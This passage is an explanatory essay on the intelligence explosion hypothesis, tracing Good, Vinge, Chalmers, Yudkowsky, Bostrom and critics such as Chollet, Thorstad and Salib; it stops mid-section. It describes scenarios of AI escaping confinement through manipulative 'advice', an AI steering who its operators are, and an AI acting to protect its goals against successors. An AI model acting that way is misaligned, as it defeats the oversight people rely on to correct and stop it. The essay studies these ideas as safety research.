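# The intelligence explosion hypothesis in early AI safety debates

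## What is the intelligence explosion hypothesis?

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the idea that once people build a machine that can design better machines, machines will take over the work of improvement and their intelligence will quickly rise far above the human level. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave it its best-known form in the 1960s. For decades it interested mainly science-fiction writers and a few scientists. After 2000, a few researchers concluded from it that if machines might one day improve themselves beyond anyone's control, someone should work out beforehand how to make them safe. Between about 2008 and 2018, as AI safety became a research field, people in and around it disagreed about whether an explosion was likely and whether their work depended on one.

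### Good's argument

During the Second World War Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and helped to run some of the earliest electronic computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most of the paper is a theory of how networks of neurons might store and recall meaning. The argument that made it famous fills one paragraph near the start:

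1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity (this is the definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who later gave the argument more careful premises, credits Good with the basic version in *The Singularity*. The first three steps of Good's version nearly follow from his definition, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth, which adds a claim about size and pace. Good supports this claim only with the word "unquestionably". A machine could design a successor that was only slightly better, or need fifty years to do it. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good explained "explosive"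 as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

The argument also assumes that the first ultraintelligent machine will exist. Good supported this assumption with guesses about cost. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. His 1962 essay makes the same argument in stages. The hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. Its makers could then educate the baby Newton, teach it about its own construction and have it work on a larger and cheaper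 design. Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought it unlikely.

Good's dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the earlier essay, and in the 1965 paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the twentieth century. These errors don't refute the mechanism, which doesn't specify a date, but they suggest that it is little help in predicting timing.

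Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Readers often never see this condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) both end the quotation just before it. This makes the sentence read as a promise and leaves out Good's admission that people may not know how to control the machine and will have to ask it. The condition is an odd safeguard, since the machine must already be cooperative before anyone learns how to keep it so.

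Good kept returning to the problem, and Muehlhauser (2012) collects the relevant passages in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained that a power switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend as its operators older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good's 1965 paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but the documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that he later changed his mind. In biographical notes of 1998, written for an award ceremony, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the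 machines.

### Four claims under one name

Later writers have used Good's phrase, or the looser word "singularity", for at least four claims:

- Feedback: machines will help to improve machines.
- Acceleration: the process will speed up.
- Concentration: one project will pull far ahead of the rest.
- Loss of control: people will no longer be able to direct or stop the result.

Feedback, acceleration, concentration and loss of control need not occur together, as a hypothetical laboratory shows. Suppose its AI system improves its own software, and each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9 further improvements of the same size. The first improvement leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and the series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten improvements, so there is feedback without acceleration. If the figure is 1.1 instead, each round brings more improvements than the last, and the fiftieth brings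 over a hundred. This is acceleration as long as the rounds do not grow longer. But if four rivals have similar systems, hire one another's staff and buy the same chips, all five laboratories speed up together and none gets far ahead, so there is no concentration. Suppose instead that the first laboratory keeps its methods secret and leaves the others years behind, while its system does what the operators ask and stops when told to. Then there is concentration without loss of control, although everyone outside the laboratory may have good reason to fear the people inside it.

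In a 2007 post for MIRI, the institute he had co-founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who became the best-known advocate of the hypothesis, separated a core claim from a strong one. The core claim is that minds that can raise their own intelligence will use the gain to raise it further. The strong claim adds the threshold of one, holding that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Yudkowsky was annoyed that people confused the explosion with two other ideas, the smooth exponential progress that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected and the view that nobody can predict what happens after machines outthink people. The strong forms of these three ideas conflict. For example, extending today's trends to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that smarter machines will not change those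 trends.

Davidson and colleagues, at the research organisation Forethought, expect feedback to accelerate progress only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. They also expect the concentration of power to depend on the kind of intelligence explosion. If better software were enough, power would be concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, but a much wider set of companies and countries would share it if the process also needed new chip factories.

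*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes an early scenario of Yudkowsky's in which the first self-modifying AI beyond the human level has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky called this a direct consequence of how fast the system could improve, but it follows only if nobody else is improving at a similar speed. Good had instead pictured a single dominant machine coming about by agreement. In 1962 he wanted one under the control of the United Nations, to avoid conflict, and supposed that an American and a Russian machine would meet at a summit and decide to join together.

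A later claim can be true even if the earlier ones are false. For example, people could lose control of AI systems even if those systems improve slowly and many companies run them.

### The terms of the debate

General AI, often shortened to AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a human can, unlike a program that only plays chess. Writers also speak of "human-level" AI, but the term is imprecise. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a series of online discussion notes, observes that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them. There may therefore never be a machine that is merely human-level.

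Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term in his work on the subject, and it has largely replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine", which meant much the same.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems make further improvements. The argument is much the same whether the system rewrites itself or builds a successor. In response to the joke that a selfish machine would refuse to design its own replacement, Good said that it could enlarge itself instead.

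Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. A fast takeoff within a single project that leaves the rest of the world behind is called a local takeoff or, informally, "foom". The educational site AISafety.info warns that people have used these terms with overlapping and changing meanings. It also distinguishes sudden progress from self-improvement: human researchers might stumble on a large advance by ordinary means, and AI might improve itself without a sudden jump. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a "slow" takeoff, by which he means a continuous one that eventually becomes very fast.

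Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Burden and colleagues define it relative to the values of a particular party, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. So a system could be perfectly aligned with its owner and still be a danger to everyone else. Alignment differs from control, which is the ability to correct or stop a system whatever it is pursuing. Good's word "docile" covers some of both alignment and control.

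### From an essay to a research field

Good's idea found a larger audience through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He took the word "singularity" from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann and used it to mean a point beyond which existing models of the world stop working. Computers were one way to reach it, but networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

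Vinge used an analogy to argue that the change would be fast. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while humans can imagine the outcome first and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. The analogy gives a sense of scale but can't be used to calculate a rate, and Vinge based his thirty-year forecast mostly on the trend in computer hardware.

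Vinge went further than Good's 1965 paper on control. He thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but missed that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that led to escape. Building in strict rules would also fail, because the rules would make the machine less capable and competition would favour machines without them. If he was wrong, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, so the feedback would fail to start.

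Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, on 27 July according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. According to MIRI, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and turned to alignment only when Yudkowsky realised, by 2003, that giving such a machine human values would be a problem in itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues set out a later mission statement, which names the intelligence explosion as the source of the catastrophe that the institute hoped to prevent. MIRI was a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, outside the universities. It now campaigns for a halt to AI development until somebody solves alignment.

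Its nearest academic counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, including AI. In late 2008, Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Bostrom gathered the arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Burden and colleagues note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and they suggest that the publicity may have helped attract researchers and funding.

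In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico for academic and industry researchers and people worried about superintelligence. It also published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research. The *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions his gift alongside the warnings of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wanted the whole field to take the danger seriously. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, followed in 2016. It described accidents that machine learning systems could cause, and its case for working on them did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

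Russell was unusual among established academics, and relations between MIRI and mainstream AI researchers were often poor. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, believed that the way MIRI talked about alignment had often made those researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it. Open Philanthropy had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research, and by July 2022 its support had passed $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The groups had ties despite their disagreements. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, helped Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's papers, and all four wrote "Concrete Problems"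 with two others.

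## Does the argument for it hold?

Good got from "a machine could design better machines" to an explosion in a single sentence. In 2010 Chalmers broke that sentence into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used three levels of machine. AI, in his sense, is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows, provided that no "defeater" gets in the way:

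1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect a slow takeoff. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost empty if every possible failure counted as a defeater. If better machines turn out to be too hard to design, for example, that makes a premise false and doesn't count as a defeater.

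### From human-level AI to something better

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on such a planet, so the existence of humans is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers relied mostly on the argument from simulation.

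The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI, because only some methods are extendible, meaning that people can improve them to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it so that it produces geniuses. Simulating a brain more exactly only gives a more exact copy. Programmers, however, can usually improve programs and learning algorithms. Chalmers expected AI to come from an extendible method, or from one that would soon help people find an extendible one. The premise would fail if human intelligence were already at a peak, or if human designers could reach their own level and go no further. Either would be a strange coincidence, and the premise requires only a small step beyond the best human.

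### Why the conclusion needs proportional gains

The third premise has to cover a much greater distance, from a machine slightly better than any person to one that stands to people as people stand to mice. Chalmers supports it with what he calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He then argues by induction, showing that each step guarantees the next:

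1. People can build a first machine that is δ times as intelligent as they are, where δ is some number above 1.
2. By the proportionality thesis, a designer δ times as intelligent as people can design systems at least δ times as intelligent as the best that people can design.
3. The best that people can design is at least as good as the first machine. So the first machine can design a second that is at least δ times as intelligent as itself.
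4. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, the third and so on. The nth machine is therefore at least δⁿ times as intelligent as people.

If δ is 1.1, each machine is 10% better than its designer, and the 49th machine passes a hundred times the human level. Without the thesis, the series can continue forever with little total improvement. In Chalmers's own example, a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and all the gains together come to about 21%. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh describes a similar series in which each gain is half the last and intelligence never exceeds double its starting level.

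Drew McDermott, one of the AI researchers who commented on Chalmers's paper, thought such shrinking gains made the argument unsound. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude them, because each new machine must beat its designer by at least a fixed amount. This makes the argument valid, but McDermott can then doubt that the next machine in the series will exist. Roman Yampolskiy, who defended the singularity in a reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), may share that doubt, since he also expected the easy discoveries to come first and later improvements to be rarer and smaller.

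Chalmers points out, though, that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system and for a limited number of generations, say a hundred, as long as those generations add up to superintelligence. The number needed depends on how much each generation improves on the last. If each machine is twice as intelligent as its designer, seven generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. If each is 10% more intelligent and the process stalls after ten generations, the last machine is about 2.6 times as intelligent as people. That machine would be remarkable, but its lead over people would be much smaller than a person's lead over a mouse.

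### Is intelligence one quantity?

Calling one machine "10% more intelligent" than another assumes a scale, and the choice of scale can decide whether the proportionality thesis is true. Suppose four successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test, so that each gain is 100%. Replacing each score with its base-2 logarithm gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The machines are the same, but the gains are now 100%, 50% and 33%, so returns appear to diminish. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He asks only for a measure that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence. Those judgements are good enough to separate people from mice, but they help little in deciding whether an unfamiliar machine is 10% or 5% better than its predecessor.

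Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not depend on intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science, waging war or making peace. Programming could be the self-amplifying ability, since better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. If the link is weak, programming ability could explode while the others barely improve. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are linked to make an explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the link an open question. The extent matters for safety because a machine that only programs well is a smaller threat than one that also plans and persuades well.

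François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, saw a more basic problem than measurement. In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published on 27 November 2017, he argued that the idea came from misunderstanding both intelligence and self-improving systems. Yudkowsky replied passage by passage nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

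Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. On his view, human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that the average includes worlds without any patterns, and that the actual world is not one of them. He illustrated this with rules for predicting a biased coin. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. A second rule, devised in the eighteenth century, starts out neutral and adjusts to the flips it has seen. After a couple of hundred flips it does almost as well on the first coin, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A human can go further and notice when a sequence just repeats heads, tails, tails.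 None of these predictors is good at everything, but each can handle a wider range of worlds than the one before. The theorem therefore fails as an objection, because the explosion argument depends only on greater generality in the actual world.

Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on environment and culture is harder to dismiss. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and few intellectual challenges. Chollet compared expecting more intelligence from a better brain alone to expecting more output from a factory just by speeding up its conveyor belt. He added that if raw intelligence were what counted, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and mostly they don't.

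Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs some experience, but not that it needs decades of it. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It surpassed all human players in three days, although people had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations. Yudkowsky also thought that people with exceptional IQs don't show what a very different mind could do, because human brains are too alike. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but this doesn't show that humans can't. Chalmers had given a more modest answer to similar objections in 2012. He argued that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can give the machine a robot body and other machines for company, or simulate both using more computing power.

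AlphaGo Zero supports the hypothesis less than Yudkowsky wanted. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games and learn from every result. A machine designing a better machine has to find out whether its design works, which may take a long and expensive experiment. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between the two problems, but AlphaGo Zero's success at Go can't show that he was right.

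Chollet's best point against the proportionality thesis is that no individual human can build an AI from scratch; a civilisation does it, with its books, computers and thousands of specialists. So the "people" at the start of Chalmers's induction are a civilisation, and a machine that outdoes every individual may still be a worse designer than all of them together. Yudkowsky answered with a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of opponents who had coordinated their moves online. People share their thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, and a group is much less capable than the sum of its members. A machine might have larger and faster "brains" and direct connections between them. This is a good reason to think that a machine, or many copies of one, could eventually outdo a civilisation. But the explosion would then start well beyond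 the level of the best individual human, whereas Good and Chalmers had it starting at that level.

Yudkowsky said at the outset that he was testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion. He mostly succeeded at that, since Chollet did not show that an explosion is impossible. But the jumps from chimpanzees to humans and from human Go play to AlphaGo Zero are each a single large gain, and neither shows whether one gain leads to another of the same size.

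### Can growth continue for long enough?

The philosopher David Thorstad made this gap his main target. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. What he doubts is that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it had increased by several orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons:

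- **The claim is extraordinary.** Growth that fast and that long is rare, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make it credible.
- **Good ideas get harder to find.** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s less than one.
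- **One bottleneck can slow everything.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't touch the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
- **Physical limits apply.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Better hardware brings smaller gains in intelligence.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

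Thorstad then turns to Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is surprisingly thin. Chalmers had observed that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average human, who would design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Critics can accept that the thesis held then and still expect it to fail later. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all. Thorstad finds a similar fault in Bostrom, who took the steady doubling of computer power as a sign of what roughly constant effort could achieve. The effort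 needed to sustain that doubling actually rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example seems right, and nothing else in Chalmers's paper provides the missing support. Thorstad's reasons for expecting growth to slow are less decisive. Even if each researcher makes less progress per hour, total progress need not slow if the number of researchers keeps rising, and in recursive self-improvement each advance can add more machine researchers. Computer chips kept improving for decades, even as each improvement became harder, because companies hired more researchers. The outcome therefore depends on whether machine researchers multiply or improve faster than the problems get harder, which economists and AI researchers have since tried to estimate.

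The problem of scales also applies to the fifth reason. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic, so 400 more points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows exponential gains, and the odds of winning do, though they aren't clearly a better measure of intelligence than the rating.

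Davidson and a co-author answer recent philosophical critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. This is a partial retreat, but a sensible one, because Thorstad's greatest doubts are about growth over many orders of magnitude, and people could be in serious trouble long before growth reached that scale.

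Davidson and his co-author also offer a mathematical model, which by default assumes that doubling the effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A reader on the EA Forum objected that a second copy of an AI is not like a second colleague, because it has the same ideas, training and blind spots as the first. One of the co-authors replied with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. If a company could duplicate her, the copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas hiring more people would mean settling for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader still thought that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Both points are plausible, and the dispute bears on Chollet's question of how many machines it takes to replace a civilisation.

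Thorstad became a little more cautious about what he had shown. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), a working paper, called the growth assumptions "implausible", but the later published version, which has the same title, calls them "undersupported". The second word fits his arguments better. He shows that the defenders have not made their case, and someone who is unsure how fast machine research will progress can agree with him without expecting progress to slow down.

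### Would a machine choose to build its successor?

Even if the proportionality thesis is true and machines can build better machines, they might not do it. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely obstacle to an explosion, since people might decide against it, or an advanced system might conclude that creating a successor was not in its interests.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, developed this possibility into a full argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts from the usual reasons for people to worry about advanced AI. A capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and alignment is hard. The same reasons apply to an AI considering whether to build a better AI. When Salib writes that a system would "fear" its successor, he means that it would act as if it did.

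Salib doesn't think an AI would have an advantage over people just because it could give its successor a copy of its own goal. Suppose engineers reward an AI for every paperclip it makes, and it builds a more capable AI with the same reward. If each system gets credit only for its own paperclips, the first has created a stronger competitor for steel. The first system could avoid this by tying the successor's reward to the same running total as its own, but it may not care about that total. Natural selection favored humans who had more descendants, but humans came to care about food and sex instead. An AI may likewise have picked up other goals in training, and it would have to understand its own inner workings to pass them on. MIRI studied a formal version of this problem, in which a system has to decide whether to trust a successor that it can't fully predict.

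Whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. In three of the six possible orders, the system learns to align successors before it recognises the danger, so it never has a reason to pause. In the other three, it either stops improving itself or never starts until it has solved alignment. Salib expects systems to recognise the danger first, then learn to improve themselves, and learn alignment last, because each is harder than the one before. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around the human level, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems.

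Readers of a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, objected that a system could improve itself without creating a rival. It could move to faster processors, learn more about the world or build narrow tools. It could also make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task, or change itself a little at a time and keep backups. Salib agreed that some changes are safer, but thought the safe ones were less likely to transform what a system can do. He also pointed out that backups help only if the altered system is willing to use them, and a system whose goals have changed would want to keep its new goals. That is a fair answer about large changes, but many small, safe improvements could still take a system well beyond the human level, and by then it might be able to solve alignment for itself.

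The human parallel also weakens Salib's argument. People recognise the danger and keep building better AI, partly because they fear losing a race. Salib replies that AI systems might coordinate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code, and that the first few would have little competition. He may be right, but his argument covers only systems that decide for themselves whether to improve. If a company sets an AI to work on the next model and the AI has no view or does as it is told, its interests don't affect whether the work gets done. Salib notes this case and describes a narrow AI built for such research as extremely dangerous. He doesn't count it as self-improvement in the usual sense, but it is recursive self-improvement even when a company directs it.

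### What logic can't settle

Chalmers's argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its three premises has to accept that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence. But the induction by itself doesn't establish how soon. In the example with gains of 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, or 98 years if each generation takes two years. To get a faster result, Chalmers also assumes that later machines will run on much faster hardware. He quotes an early calculation of Yudkowsky's in which machine researchers need two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the machines have doubled their speed infinitely often. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general condition for infinite growth in a finite time: the lengths of the generations must add up to a finite total, while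 the gains add up to an infinite one. No physical machine can achieve infinite gains, but an explosion in the ordinary sense needs only enough large gains, in quick enough succession, before the machines reach physical limits.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a test of the rest of the argument. A superteacher is someone whom people have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that it fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and because the human brain limits how far the process can go. Machine design may differ in both respects, but the argument's form doesn't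 establish whether it does.

The evidence would have to come from successive generations of real systems. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, warns that a few generations of better improvers do not imply sustained acceleration. It calls for researchers to study each generation's gains together with the time and resources it takes, and to check whether progress in AI research carries over to other abilities. Even a long record would cover only machines already built, so Thorstad could still ask, as he did about Turing, what happens further along the curve.

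## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the question of how fast machine intelligence would grow into a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by how skillfully it is applied. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of good work brings only a small gain. The equation gives a forecast only when combined with assumptions about how each quantity changes as the system improves, and different assumptions lead to completely different forecasts. In the table below, I stands for intelligence and t for time in years. Every case starts at I = 1, with intelligence initially rising at one unit a year.

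| Who does the work | Recalcitrance | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with constant effort | Constant | dI/dt = 1 | Steady growth: I = 11 after ten years |
| The system, with effort equal to I | Constant | dI/dt = I | Exponential growth: I doubles every 8.3 months and is about 22,000 after ten years |
| The system, with effort equal to I | Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | Unbounded growth: I = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven and infinite after twelve |
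| The system, with effort equal to I | Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 1 | Steady growth again |

In the last case, the system does all the work of improving itself, but no explosion occurs because the work gets harder exactly as fast as the system gets better at it.

In real projects, people would keep contributing after the system begins to help. If people supply 100 units of effort and the system supplies 1, the system's share is about 1% and growth looks steady. Once the system supplies more than 100 units, it contributes more than everyone else together, a point Bostrom called the crossover. A long record of steady progress under human researchers would therefore be poor evidence about progress after the crossover.

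Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be fairly low around the human level. For instance, a system that had learned to read well could absorb much of what people have written, and its owners could run it on many more computers. These are good reasons to expect a jump in capability, but they are weak evidence that recalcitrance would stay low afterward, because the system can absorb that writing only once and buying more computers gets expensive.

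The equation also lacks units. Nobody has an independent way of measuring recalcitrance, so if progress is slower than predicted, a believer can always say recalcitrance was higher than expected.

### What evolution, chess and computer chips can show

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published a year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky (2013) called for estimates of an unknown quantity, the return on cognitive reinvestment. More computing power, faster computers and better algorithms all produce more thinking, and an AI can use that thinking to improve all three. The return is how much additional thinking the AI gains for the thinking it puts in.

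He explained the question using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above one. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

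Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but it adds to his older point about a threshold of one by showing that growth by the same factor per round can be slow or violent, depending on how long each round takes. An AI would have to wait years for its returns if it needed a new chip factory before it could improve, but not if it could rewrite its own software or get more existing computers.

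He then sketched what the world would look like for three values of k:

- With k below one there is an "intelligence fizzle". Engineers build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of such AIs achieve only logarithmically more than one. Hiring people is cheaper.
- With k slightly above one there is an "intelligence combustion". AI takes over more and more of the world's mental work, and the economy gradually speeds up until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
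- With prompt k far above one there is an intelligence explosion, in which a single system improves itself quickly with what is already at hand and only afterwards needs to build anything.

History ought to help choose between them, and Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". One problem is that it uses time to measure difficulty. If clever rivals and better tools made a large brain more useful over time, selection for intelligence would have grown stronger, and evolution could have made much harder improvements in a similar time. Shulman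 and Bostrom's objection applies here too, since only a lineage whose brains kept improving could ask the question.

Even if the comparison is sound, it concerns only recalcitrance. Evolution didn't become a better designer when hominids became cleverer, so the record contains no reinvestment. Yudkowsky used this to support his side. People have reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computing for thousands of years, but they couldn't enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than humanity's. The direction he predicted is reasonable, but his argument doesn't supply a value for k.

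Chess programs, which Thorstad also cited, are the usual evidence that an intelligence explosion would fizzle. Besides the problem with logarithmic ratings, the comparison is flawed because a chess program can't use its skill at chess to write a better chess program. The ratings curve shows how much better programs got at one game as some people improved the algorithms and others improved the chips.

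Computer hardware is a closer analogy, because engineers use computers to design computers. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Optimists see a technology that improved exponentially, while sceptics point to the eighteenfold rise in research effort behind it. Yudkowsky doubted that either side could just extend the curve. He borrowed an argument from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that a pattern in past data can break once the behaviour that produced it changes. While chips improved, the engineers' brains ran at the same speed. If the engineers ran on their own chips, each faster chip would also give them more thinking time before the next one was due. But factories would still take years to build, and the faster engineers would spend much of their time waiting for them.

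In 2013, Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate the answer. He wanted each camp to write down its growth curve and state which historical facts would refute it.

### The returns parameter

Economists who study growth already had a suitable curve, because they had long treated research as a kind of production with researchers going in and better technology coming out. Applied to AI, the equation is:

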